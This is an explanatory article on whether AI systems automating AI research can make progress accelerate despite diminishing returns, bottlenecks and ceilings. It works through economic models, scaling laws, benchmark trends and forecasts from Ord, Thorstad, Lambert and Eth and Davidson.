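# Can compounding returns and breakthroughs outweigh the limits on AI progress?

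## What limits, compounding and breakthroughs mean here

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have grown more capable year after year, and forecasters disagree about whether the pace will slow, hold or rise. In most technologies, researchers make the easy gains first, and each further gain takes more research effort than the last, a pattern economists call diminishing returns. AI may be an exception, because AI systems can do part of the research that leads to better AI systems, and because researchers may discover new methods when the old ones stop producing gains. The dispute is about whether either of these could keep progress from slowing if every doubling of AI capability takes more research than the last.

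Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first doubling of capability takes 100 researcher-years of work and each later doubling takes 30% more than the one before, so the next two take 130 and 169. A team of 100 people with unchanging tools finishes the first doubling in a year, the second in 1.3 years and the third in 1.7, so progress slows. To keep doubling capability every year, the team has to raise its output by 30% with each doubling. If output rises faster, say by 62.5%, the doublings take 1 year, then 0.8, then 0.64, and progress accelerates even though each doubling is harder than the last.

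| Path | Rise in research output with each doubling | Years for the first three doublings | Years for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fading | none | 1, 1.3, 1.7 | about 43 |
| Exponential | 30% | 1, 1, 1 | 10 |
| Accelerating | 62.5% | 1, 0.8, 0.64 | about 4.5 |

Ten doublings multiply capability about a thousandfold. The tenth doubling alone takes more than ten years on the fading path, while any number of doublings fits inside five years on the accelerating path. Taken literally, the accelerating path would mean unlimited capability by a fixed date. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone working on such models believes this. They expect the equations to stop matching reality before then, for instance because capability nears an upper limit, so a path can accelerate for years and still flatten afterwards.

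### Limits

The word "limit" covers several things in this debate, and they have different consequences.

The limit in the example above is that each advance takes more research than the last. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the obvious ones. Crowding adds to the work needed, because people working on the same problem at the same time duplicate some of each other's effort. This limit slows progress but doesn't stop it, so even on the fading path, capability eventually passes every level. The standard economic models of research have the same property, though Ord regards it as a by-product of their simple equations and sees no reason why progress in real research couldn't stop.

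A bottleneck is an input or task that limits the whole process however much everything else improves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) considers a training process with two necessary parts, where the total computing power needed is the sum of what each part uses. Say each part uses 50 units. If AI systems keep halving what one part uses but cannot improve the other, the total falls from 100 to 75, then to 62.5, and never gets below 50, so overall efficiency can at most double. The result is a "growth spurt" that stalls unless AI starts to improve the second part too. The paper's list of possible bottlenecks in AI research includes human judgement about which ideas to pursue, computing power for experiments, and data.

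A ceiling is a level that progress cannot pass. Physics sets some ceilings, such as how much computation a given amount of matter and energy can support. Others come from the task. No system can answer more than 100% of questions correctly, and if the low-level code that runs a model on its chips already works at 50% efficiency, engineers can at most double that. Ord also lists ceilings that belong to a method: the best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network (the kind of program behind today's AI) may fall far short of the best program that could run on the same hardware. A new method can take progress past an old method's ceiling, but not past the limits of physics or a perfect test score.

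### Compounding

Compounding, or a feedback loop, means that better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems speed up the research that yields better algorithms. Most technologies arguably have a loop of this sort, so what matters is how strong it is. Cunningham and colleagues call progress a self-sustaining acceleration when it speeds up with no growth in outside inputs such as staff or chips. The test is how much a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the rate of further improvement, counting every channel through which it does so. If the rate rises by less than 1%, growth fades; at exactly 1%, growth is exponential; above 1%, it accelerates. Other researchers measure the returns to research effort, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The dividing line for that measure is also 1.

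The debate began in 1965 with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the statistician I. J. Good. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, he argued, this machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". His argument assumes that each improvement is about as easy as the last.

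The philosopher David Chalmers later put the assumption into a formula in which an increase in the designers' intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) takes this up as the core question. If each increase yields only half as much, a first gain of 10 points leads to a gain of 5, then 2.5, and so on. Good's loop keeps running in that case, but the gains shrink toward zero and add up to only 20 points.

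How fast a loop runs depends on both its strength and how long each round takes. Yudkowsky gives the example of the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, though he warns that AI need not behave like uranium. Each neutron led to 1.0006 new ones on average, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes because the reaction depended on a small share of neutrons that emerge late. If the prompt neutrons, which emerge almost immediately, had reached 1.0006 on their own, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The equivalent delay for AI is the cycle time, which is the time from one AI system to the successor it helps to build.

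### Breakthroughs

A breakthrough is a new method or discovery that raises capability, or its rate of growth, well beyond what refining the old method gave. People use the word for events that look different on a chart.

Some breakthroughs are jumps in the level of capability. If capability has doubled every year and a new method quadruples it overnight, that is two years of progress at once. Such a jump in a measured trend is a discontinuity, and its size is the number of years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. Growth may then resume at the old pace, with capability four times higher than it would have been.

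A change in growth rate makes the trend steeper without a sudden jump. If the doubling time drops from a year to six months and stays there, after four years capability is 16 times higher than the old trend would have put it. AI may have gone through such a change recently. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best models gained about 8 points a year on Epoch's capability index before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. Epoch links the change to the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, and to more reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. The link is loose, because the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, five months after the rate changed. Epoch also urges caution about its scores from before 2023, and the slower rate is partly based on them.

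A breakthrough can also start a new S-curve. Progress within one method often begins slowly, speeds up and then flattens as the method nears its ceiling. In the usual equation, the gain per year is k × A × (1 − A/K), where A is capability, K is the ceiling and k is the growth rate at the start. At 1% of the ceiling, the growth rate is still 99% of k, so the curve is nearly exponential. At 50%, the rate has fallen by half. A new method has its own curve with a higher ceiling. It may start below the old method and overtake it later, in which case no jump appears. A series of such curves, each taking over as the last one flattens, can add up to a steady trend, so a breakthrough can renew progress without making it faster than before.

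The same equation explains why it is hard to estimate a ceiling from a trend line. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports no sign of growth slowing. But METR declines to fit an S-curve to its data, because when the data cover only the left side of the curve, tiny differences in them produce wildly different estimates of the ceiling. The lack of a visible slowdown is therefore weak evidence that no ceiling is near.

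### How to measure progress, and where the measures stand

Everything so far has treated "a doubling of capability" as if someone could read it off a dial. Researchers have three main substitutes.

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computation a developer needs to train a model to a fixed level of capability. By one measure from Cunningham and colleagues, the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5 times a year. The published estimates they collect of the yearly efficiency gain range from 1.5 times, for the first phase of training at small scale, to 10 times, for the whole development process. The estimates differ partly because they cover different things and partly because of the method. Researchers usually attribute to efficiency whatever growth in capability the growth in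 computing power does not explain, and outsiders have only uncertain figures for the computing power used by models since 2024. Reaching an old level of capability with less computation also does not guarantee that a new level is within reach, and some algorithmic improvements help only in very large training runs.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) comes closer to measuring capability itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes a single score built from nearly 40 benchmarks, or standard tests for AI models. Combining many tests lets Epoch AI compare models over periods long enough for any single test to max out. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, is at 130 on the scale, and GPT-5, from August 2025, is at 150. Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 154 in November 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 151.5 to 158.4, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress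 has sped up*. As of early September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the frontier score had risen 14 points a year since September 2024. The first reasoning model on its list, o1-mini, scored 136.6, and a straight line from there at that rate reaches about 165 by September 2026.

A single ECI score hides how uneven a model's abilities are. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), an independent reworking of the index, splits it into four abilities. It places AI models above every human group on scientific knowledge and reasoning, roughly level with skilled generalists on carrying out multi-step tasks, and still below human experts on "fluid intelligence". The placement of the human groups is uncertain because four of the ten runs of the statistical model converged on a somewhat different answer. Even so, a system can gain many ECI points without improving much at the abilities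 research needs most.

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which METR estimates an AI model succeeds half the time. To measure task length, METR pays skilled professionals to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that take people two hours, and models usually finish far sooner. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's results on individual tasks can vary widely. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

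The latest time horizon is at the limit of what METR's tasks can measure reliably. On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Lower values are also uncertain. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), one attempt to correct for errors in the human task times lowered the best models' horizons by about 30%, and METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

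The tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and they don't require knowing a company's history or working with other people. Ord argues that even an infinite horizon would show only perfect reliability on tasks of this kind, and that such a system might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples.

Ord raises a more basic difficulty for any argument about fading or accelerating growth. Chess programs have improved in a roughly straight line on the Elo scale, the usual rating for players. But Elo is logarithmic, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. The ECI is similarly ambiguous. Its frontier rises in a straight line, but Cunningham and colleagues define capability as the exponential of the ECI score, which makes the same rise exponential growth. Whether progress counts as faster than exponential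 can therefore depend on the scale. A bend on a single measure, like the one Epoch dates to April 2024, is easier to interpret than the claim that AI capability "doubles" at some rate.

There are four main positions on this question. The first is that diminishing returns will win, because the research needed for each gain will grow faster than money or AI assistance can raise research output. The second is that returns will compound, with AI systems raising research output faster than the problems get harder, at least until progress hits a bottleneck or ceiling. The third is that new methods will keep making progress possible beyond the limits of old ones. The fourth accepts that breakthroughs will come but holds that the trend so far already includes the effect of past breakthroughs, so future ones will continue the trend rather than accelerate it.

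## The case that diminishing returns win

People who expect limits to win point to other fields where economists have measured both research effort and results. In those fields, steady progress has usually taken more and more researchers. If AI follows this pattern, its progress will slow once developers can no longer keep multiplying their spending, unless AI systems do enough of the research to compensate. People who hold this view think AI systems won't do enough, because research would get harder for them just as it does for humans.

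### Each gain takes more research

The standard evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues. They define research productivity as a field's growth rate divided by its number of researchers. If 1,000 researchers raise chip density by 35% a year, and it later takes 2,000 to achieve the same growth, research productivity has halved. They count researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of highly educated workers. This measure includes spending on equipment as well as staff, and gives less weight to less talented recruits, who earn less.

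The paper's best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Keeping up that pace took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. An earlier version of the paper (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) gives a range of 8 to 26 times, depending on how much of the industry's research is counted. It also gives figures for other fields.

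| Field | Period | Rise in research effort | Change in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | fell 18-fold |
| Corn yields (seed research) | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | fell 52-fold |
| Wheat yields (seed research) | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | fell 12-fold |
| Cotton yields (seed research and crop protection) | 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | rose about 1.7-fold |
| New medicines approved in the US | 1970–2007 | 9-fold | fell 11-fold |
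| Years of life saved from heart disease (clinical trials) | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | fell 25-fold |
| Whole US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | fell 41-fold |

Research productivity usually falls, but the size of the fall varies. For all cancers together, it fell by a factor of only 1.2 if every published study counts as research effort, but by 4.8 if only clinical trials do. The productivity of research on new medicines partly recovered after 2007, and in 2014 it was a fifth of its 1970 level. For cotton, research productivity did not fall, at least on the broader measure of research.

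These figures also depend on treating percentage growth as the natural unit of progress, except those for medicines and heart disease, which count new drugs and years of life saved. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a comment on an early draft, calls that choice odd. After 25 doublings, chips were about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s. The next doubling would add as many transistors as all the earlier ones combined, so it is hardly surprising that it takes more people than the first did. Bloom and colleagues partly concede this, writing that a more accurate title might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. That is the right question for the dispute about AI, though, which depends on whether each doubling takes more effort than the last.

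Chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014 while the number of researchers needed rose 18-fold, so each doubling took only about 14% more researchers than the one before. If denser chips had raised the output of chip researchers by more than 14% with every doubling, progress would have sped up with no extra hiring. In corn, the difficulty rose much faster. Yields of the main US crops only roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, so a 23-fold rise in corn seed research accompanied about one doubling at most. Ideas got harder to find in both fields, but a modest feedback loop would have outweighed the rising difficulty in chips and fallen far short in corn. The general finding therefore can't settle whether diminishing returns win in AI without an estimate of how fast AI research gets harder.

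Bloom and colleagues suggest that research productivity in chips may have fallen so fast because the industry expanded its research so fast, which used up the available ideas sooner. AI research has also been expanding quickly, which is one reason to expect further progress to get harder quickly.

Bloom and colleagues find that new fields of research have not fully made up for the exhaustion of old ones. In principle they could, because a limit on one method is not a limit on the whole field. Steam power gave way to electricity, then came the internal combustion engine and the semiconductor, and perhaps new fields keep opening while old ones run dry. The paper tests this with an extreme case in which nobody can improve an existing product line and growth comes only from inventing new lines. If new lines fully made up for the exhaustion of old ones, research productivity for the economy as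 a whole would hold steady, but it fell by a factor of 41. According to *Bang for the R&D Buck Is in a Long, Steady Decline*, a summary from NBER, which published the paper's 2017 version, the US has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate.

This is a good argument against the claim that new fields let progress continue with no more research effort than before, but a weaker one against the more modest claim that they keep progress going, because US growth continued. Most of the 41-fold fall comes from growth in research effort, and less than a factor of two comes from slower productivity growth in the economy.

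### Why AI researchers may not escape

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) applies this evidence to AI. He argues against the claim that self-improving AI systems will grow more intelligent at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude beyond humans. To show how strong that claim is, he cites a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks such a forecast starts out improbable and needs a great deal of evidence, more than extrapolating recent growth can provide. For example, a well-known model from 1960 fitted the accelerating growth of the world's population and projected that it would become infinite by 2026, but growth slowed.

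Thorstad's next premise is that good ideas run out in AI as they do elsewhere. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The easy fish are caught first, and those that remain are deeper and warier, whoever is fishing. He argues that the rising difficulty of research is likewise a feature of the problem, so it remains when AI systems take over. He makes an exception for the part of the difficulty that comes from each generation of humans having more existing knowledge to master before it can add anything, because AI systems are very good at holding large amounts of knowledge.

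Even a slow rise in difficulty becomes large over many rounds. If each round of self-improvement takes 10% more work than the last, the fiftieth takes more than 100 times as much as the first. But Thorstad concedes that diminishing returns may not be a severe threat to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. This matters because many forecasts of faster AI progress concern the next few years and depend on far fewer than fifty rounds.

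### Bottlenecks and physical ceilings

Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks works even if ideas stay plentiful. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but not the remaining tenth, the whole process gets at most ten times faster. In AI research, he expects the parts that are hard to speed up to include software refined for decades, such as search algorithms, which may already be close to the best achievable. Hardware also depends on mines, factories and power supplies, and nobody can make all of those thousands of times more efficient overnight. Experiments and training runs also take time.

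The number of researchers who can usefully work at once may be another bottleneck. If each experiment depends on the result of the previous one, a million AI researchers may be only slightly faster than a thousand. The usual models of an intelligence explosion depend on how quickly ideas get harder to find and how strongly progress responds to more research. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* also considers how quickly better technology raises the limit on useful parallel work.

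Bottlenecks limit acceleration, but the limit may be high. In Thorstad's example, work that used to take ten years would take one. A person could accept his argument in full and still expect extremely fast progress for a while, followed by a slowdown when the remaining tenth of the work begins to limit the pace.

Thorstad uses Moore's law again in his argument from physical limits. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times the width of a typical atom. Packing more of them together produces heat that current designs can't safely handle, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. He accepts that engineers may find ways around a particular limit, but he expects growth to slow while they look, and perhaps afterwards too.

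The writer Magnus Vinding makes the related argument that some of the largest improvements in a technology can happen only once. Long-distance messages used to travel at the speed of a horse, and signals in optical fibre now travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light. No later invention can repeat that gain, because the speed of light allows at most another 50%. AI has had one-time gains too. A developer who moves training from general-purpose chips to specialised ones gets a large saving, but can't make the same move again. Rapid progress that comes from several such moves is therefore a poor guide to the pace after them.

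The main reply to the argument from ceilings is that a distant ceiling would not slow AI progress much over the next decade. On an S-curve, capability that has risen tenfold, from 1% of the ceiling to 10%, still grows at 90% of its initial rate. The ceiling matters in the near future only if it is close, perhaps within two to five times AI's current capability. Some chip designs may be that close to their physical limits. Nobody has a good estimate for AI as a whole, and the physical limits that Thorstad describes apply to hardware, so they don't settle how much software could improve.

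### More computation buys smaller gains

Thorstad's last premise is that intelligence grows more slowly than the resources behind it. He cites Neil Thompson and colleagues, who surveyed chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In each field, the computing power used grew exponentially while performance improved linearly at best. Thorstad also argues from transistor counts. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had risen in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. Few people would accept that, and anyone who does has to explain what "33 million times more intelligent" means.

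The evidence from games is weaker than it looks because of the problem with scales that Ord raised. A linear rise in chess or Go ratings already means exponentially better odds of winning. Thorstad invites critics to supply a measure of ability that rises exponentially. Cunningham and colleagues supply one by defining capability as the exponential of the ECI score, though the exponential rise comes from their choice of scale. A safer, narrower conclusion is that, on the measures people ordinarily use for these tasks, each equal improvement has required multiplying the computing power.

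Scaling laws describe this pattern in AI training. They relate a model's error, usually how badly it predicts text it was not trained on, to the model's size and the computation and data used to train it. The relation is a power law, which for computation is error = a × C^(−b), where C is the computation used in training and a and b are constants that researchers fit to the results of many training runs.

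If b is 0.05, a value assumed for this example, a developer has to multiply computation by 0.9^(−1/0.05), or about 8.2, to cut error by 10%. The example also assumes that the first model cost $100 million and that the price of computation stays the same.

| Model | Error (first model = 100) | Training cost |
|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | $100 million |
| Second | 90 | $820 million |
| Third | 81 | $6.8 billion |
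| Fourth | 73 | $56 billion |

Each step cuts error by the same percentage and costs about eight times as much as the one before. Halving the error would take about a million times the original computation. But the outcome is very sensitive to b. If b is 0.1, the fourth model costs $2.4 billion instead of $56 billion.

This calculation holds the training method fixed, but a better method lowers the cost in every row of the table. If algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of 2.5 each year, roughly what Cunningham and colleagues found for matching GPT-2, developers can pay for one of these steps in about 2.3 years without spending more, provided the savings carry over to larger models. The reply that a limit on one method is not a limit on the field is strongest here, because a scaling law gives the cost of progress only for people who keep using the same method.

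The calculation also doesn't measure how much a 10% cut in error improves a model's abilities. The cut could make the model slightly more fluent, or it could let the model complete a long task it would otherwise fail. The power law is solid evidence that each further cut in error takes more resources, but much weaker evidence that each further gain in useful abilities does. Thorstad's point that the leading scaling laws allow several inputs to become bottlenecks still holds, since a developer who runs short of data can't fully make up for it with more computation.

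### A weak argument from test scores

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) looks for diminishing returns more directly, by comparing spending on AI research with results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI models that covers dozens of school and professional subjects. Yearly gains on MMLU fell from 16.1 percentage points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025, while yearly spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion. El Louadi reads this as evidence that developers are paying more for smaller gains.

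No model can score above 100% on MMLU, so gains on the test had to shrink, however fast the models were improving. The questions have four options, so a model that guesses at random gets about 25%. Five yearly gains of 16.1 points would take even that model to 105.5%.

Yearly gains in test scores would shrink even if progress were speeding up. Suppose a model gets 40% of the questions wrong, and the models of the next three years make a half, a third and a quarter as many errors as their predecessors. Each model cuts errors by a larger proportion than the last, but the scores go from 60% to 80%, 93.3% and 98.3%, so the yearly gains are 20, 13.3 and 5 points. The spending figures are also a poor match for the scores, because they appear to be totals for the whole industry, while a test score belongs to one model. The ECI, which doesn't depend on any single test, showed faster gains after April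 2024.

El Louadi also argues that the error of AI models has fallen smoothly since 2012, with no sign of the bend that self-improvement would cause. But he used a scaling law to predict the errors in his chart from the growth in training computation, rather than measuring them. Because this method leaves out algorithms, the line would stay smooth even if AI systems had begun to speed up the discovery of better ones.

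### Losses in the loop

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter *Interconnects*, looks at what happens inside the companies that train models, whereas the arguments so far mostly concern how hard the problem gets. He accepts that AI systems already help to build their successors and expects them to become central to that work. He also expects at least a year of rapid progress, but denies that the process will run away. *Lossy self-improvement* (Lambert, 2026) lists three conditions for runaway progress: models must be able to keep producing better models, each generation must bring a larger improvement than the last, and the loop must keep running without losing efficiency. Lambert thinks friction will undermine all three, and that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

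One source of friction is that AI systems automate the wrong part of research. AI agents can run experiments on their own to improve a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, but a model with lower error isn't always more useful to people. Lambert says that more than 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training comes from gaining the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other things. He says the best researchers get many separate ideas to work together, which he considers a very different skill from improving one score.

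He also expects waste to grow with scale, because more agents working on a problem repeat more of each other's work. He bases this on what Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen called the complexity brake, the idea that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. In support, Lambert quotes a passage about a study which found that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. Patent counts are a rough measure of progress at best, since trivial and major inventions count equally.

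Lambert's description of the work is more persuasive than his conclusion about the trend. He doesn't estimate how much of the gain from AI assistance is lost to friction, and progress can accelerate even if much of it is. In the invented example at the start, each doubling of capability took 30% more research than the one before, and AI assistance raised research output by 62.5% with each doubling. If friction removed half of that increase, output would still rise by just over 31%, slightly more than the 30% needed to keep pace. If friction removed two-thirds, output would rise by about 21% and progress would slow.

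## The case that compounding research outruns diminishing returns

People who expect AI progress to speed up accept most of the evidence from chips, crops and medicines, and agree that each doubling of capability will take more research than the last. But humans did the research in those fields, and multiplying the number of researchers took money and decades. They argue that once AI systems do the research, every improvement in AI also enlarges the research workforce, which may then grow faster than the research gets harder.

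In the invented example at the start, research output rose by between 0% and 62.5% with each doubling. Under full automation, it would rise by 100% if better software let the same chips run twice as many AI researchers and they didn't duplicate each other's work. Progress would then slow only if each doubling took more than twice as much research as the one before.

### Jones's equation

Most versions of the argument start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones, later one of Bloom's co-authors, published in 1995:

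rate of improvement in A = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of the technology. For AI it usually means software efficiency, or how much research AI systems can do with a given amount of computation. L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is a constant for each researcher's productivity.

The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers improve the technology twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they improve it only about 1.4 times as fast, because some of them repeat each other's work or get in each other's way.

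The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Its effect is easier to see in the percentage growth rate, which is the equation divided by A, or δ × L^λ × A^(−β). If the number of researchers stays the same and β is 1, the growth rate halves every time the technology doubles. If β is 0.5, it falls by about 29% with each doubling. For any β above zero, a fixed number of researchers produces a lower growth rate as the technology improves.

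β is a net figure. Better technology also helps the people who improve it, as faster computers help chip designers, and β already takes account of that help. In traditional industries from farming to semiconductors, according to Cunningham and colleagues, the help falls well short of what a fixed number of researchers would need to keep growth steady.

Growth continues in Jones's model because the number of researchers grows. For the growth rate to hold steady, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, so the technology grows λ/β times as fast as the research workforce. This ratio is r, the returns to research effort. If research effort grows by 10% a year and r is 1.5, the technology improves by about 15% a year.

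The same ratio, r, is the number of times the technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. With λ at 1, the equation implies that A^β is proportional to cumulative research, so when that research doubles, A^β doubles and A doubles 1/β times. Each doubling of the technology takes twice as much research as the last if r is 1, about 1.6 times as much if r is 1.5, and about 2.7 times as much if r is 0.7. Because r depends only on research effort and its results, economists can estimate it while humans still do the research.

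### Replacing the researchers with software

The next step is to replace the human researchers with AI systems. The amount of AI labour is then L = C × A, where C is the computing power that runs the AI researchers and A is how much research they do per unit of computation. Putting this into Jones's equation gives:

rate of improvement in A = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by A again gives a growth rate of δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β). If the stock of chips is fixed, this rate rises with A when λ is greater than β, stays constant when they are equal and falls when λ is smaller. Since r is λ/β, progress accelerates when r is above 1. So r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down when AIs do the research, whereas with human researchers it only determines how much progress a given amount of hiring yields.

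Ord gives the same derivation but uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, which Cunningham and colleagues also compare with 1 in their test for self-sustaining acceleration. Ord's r and the r used here always fall on the same side of 1, but their values differ. If λ is 1 and β is two-thirds, r is 1.5 as defined here and about 1.33 as Ord defines it.

The growth rate also determines how long each doubling takes. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) derive a rule for this. In the simple case here, each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. The table applies this rule with λ = 1. The values of r are illustrative, and the unit of time is the length of the first doubling.

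| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | First five doublings | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | about 35% longer | 1, 1.35, 1.81, 2.44, 3.28 | about 53 |
| 1 | the same | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 10 |
| 1.5 | about 21% shorter | 1, 0.79, 0.63, 0.5, 0.4 | about 4.4 |

At an r of 1.5, each doubling takes about 79% as long as the one before, so an infinite series of doublings would take only about 4.8 times as long as the first. If the first took six months, the equation would reach infinity in about two and a half years.

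Only r determines whether progress accelerates, but both r and λ determine how sharply. If λ is 0.5 and r is still 1.5, each doubling takes 89% as long as the one before, and the infinite series of doublings takes about 9.2 times as long as the first, instead of 4.8 times.

Nobody expects the doublings to continue forever, because software on a fixed set of chips can only get so good. Davidson and Houlden model this limit by lowering r a little with each doubling until it reaches zero. They guess that the limit is between 6 and 16 factors of ten above the first AI systems that can fully automate AI research. If it is 10 factors of ten above, or about 33 doublings, and r starts at 1.5, then r drops below 1 after about 11 doublings. Software would by then be about 2,000 times better than at the start, and progress would slow after that. Progress would speed up for only the first third of the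 doublings, but a 2,000-fold improvement would still be enormous.

Their forecast is more modest than the equation alone would give. They estimate about a 60% chance that software alone packs more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it packs in more than ten. They describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

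### Eth and Davidson's version

The fullest statement of the argument is *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson for the research organisation Forethought. They ask what would happen if AI systems could do all the work of AI research, from choosing questions to designing, running and analysing experiments, while the stock of chips stayed the same. They answer that there would be a large one-time increase in research effort, followed by the feedback loop.

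The increase happens because training a model takes far more compute than running a copy of it. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the chips used to train a leading model could afterwards run probably hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and they expected the number to reach many millions within a few years. The first AI systems to match human experts may be slow, though. If they have to think for thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, ten million copies do the work of only a few thousand people. Eth and Davidson expect efficiency gains to reduce that thinking time soon afterwards. As a rough figure, they suggest that software efficiency might go from doubling about every six months to doubling every month or two.

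They explain the second stage with a toy model. The available chips can run one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling requires six papers, it takes three months, and progress is slowing. If it requires three papers, it takes a month and a half, and progress is accelerating. The pace stays the same if it requires four papers, twice as many as the first doubling.

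In the toy model, AI researchers only become more efficient to run, but the actual definition of r also covers improvements in their ability. An improvement in ability counts as one doubling of software if it adds as much research output as doubling efficiency would. This keeps the equation simple, but nobody has a reliable way to convert gains in ability into doublings of software.

Eth and Davidson's best guess is that r would lie between about 0.5 and 2 if the stock of chips stayed fixed, so they consider acceleration plausible but aren't confident of it. Their range includes all three values of r in the table.

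Even if each doubling of software progress takes longer than the last, progress could be dramatic for a while. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would improve about 30-fold in ten months. Eth and Davidson very roughly compare this with the combined gains from a year of better software, better chips and higher spending today. Showing that r is below 1 therefore rules out runaway progress, but not a very fast year. If AI researchers start out slow and expensive, however, the first doubling takes longer and so do all the others.

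Eth and Davidson give two reasons to expect each doubling of research effort to yield a steady number of doublings in software. The first is that researchers find the easy ideas early, so each new one takes more work, while each idea improves software by a percentage rather than a fixed amount. The second is that in industries such as aerospace and shipbuilding, costs have fallen by a regular percentage with each doubling of total production. That evidence is about production rather than research, and they accept that the relationship may turn out to be an artefact.

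Thorstad's physical limits leave open how much software could improve, and Eth and Davidson see no good reason to expect its ceiling to be only slightly above human ability. Humans are presumably just the first species clever enough to do science, rather than the cleverest possible. The first AI systems that can automate AI research will also probably take orders of magnitude more computation to train than a human brain uses while growing up, so it should be possible to make learning much more efficient. This is a reasonable argument that there is room for software to improve, but weaker evidence that researchers can make those improvements quickly, since evolution took a very long time to produce the brain.

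### The argument in 2026

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) restates the argument. Its 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. In the mechanism it describes, AI systems expand the effective research workforce as they get better and faster at research, and this workforce then builds better AI systems, which expand it again.

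Chan and colleagues estimate how many AI researchers could work at once from the amount of text that AI systems can generate. OpenAI alone has enough chips to produce about 10 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, per day. In one set of tests, AI models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks during runs of up to eight hours, roughly one working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, and they allow for ten times more or fewer. The leading companies currently employ thousands. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as top human researchers will need no more computing power than today's systems. Eth and Davidson's point about slow thinkers casts doubt on that assumption.

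A workforce of that size wouldn't necessarily speed up research in proportion. Chan and colleagues argue that the effect could still be large, since AI progress would probably slow dramatically with a tenth as many human researchers, or with researchers working at a tenth of their speed. That is plausible, but losing nine-tenths of a team can slow research much more than multiplying the team by ten speeds it up, because a larger team gets to the less promising ideas and duplicates more work.

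They also write that, after full automation, even the current pace of efficiency gains would multiply the number of automated researchers by 100 within months or years, whereas the number of US researchers took seven decades to grow that much. They base the estimate for automated researchers on the price of running a model at a fixed level of ability, which has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold per year depending on the task. At those rates, a 100-fold increase would take between eight months and just over two years. Part of the fall in price comes from cheaper hardware, so it would take longer with software gains alone.

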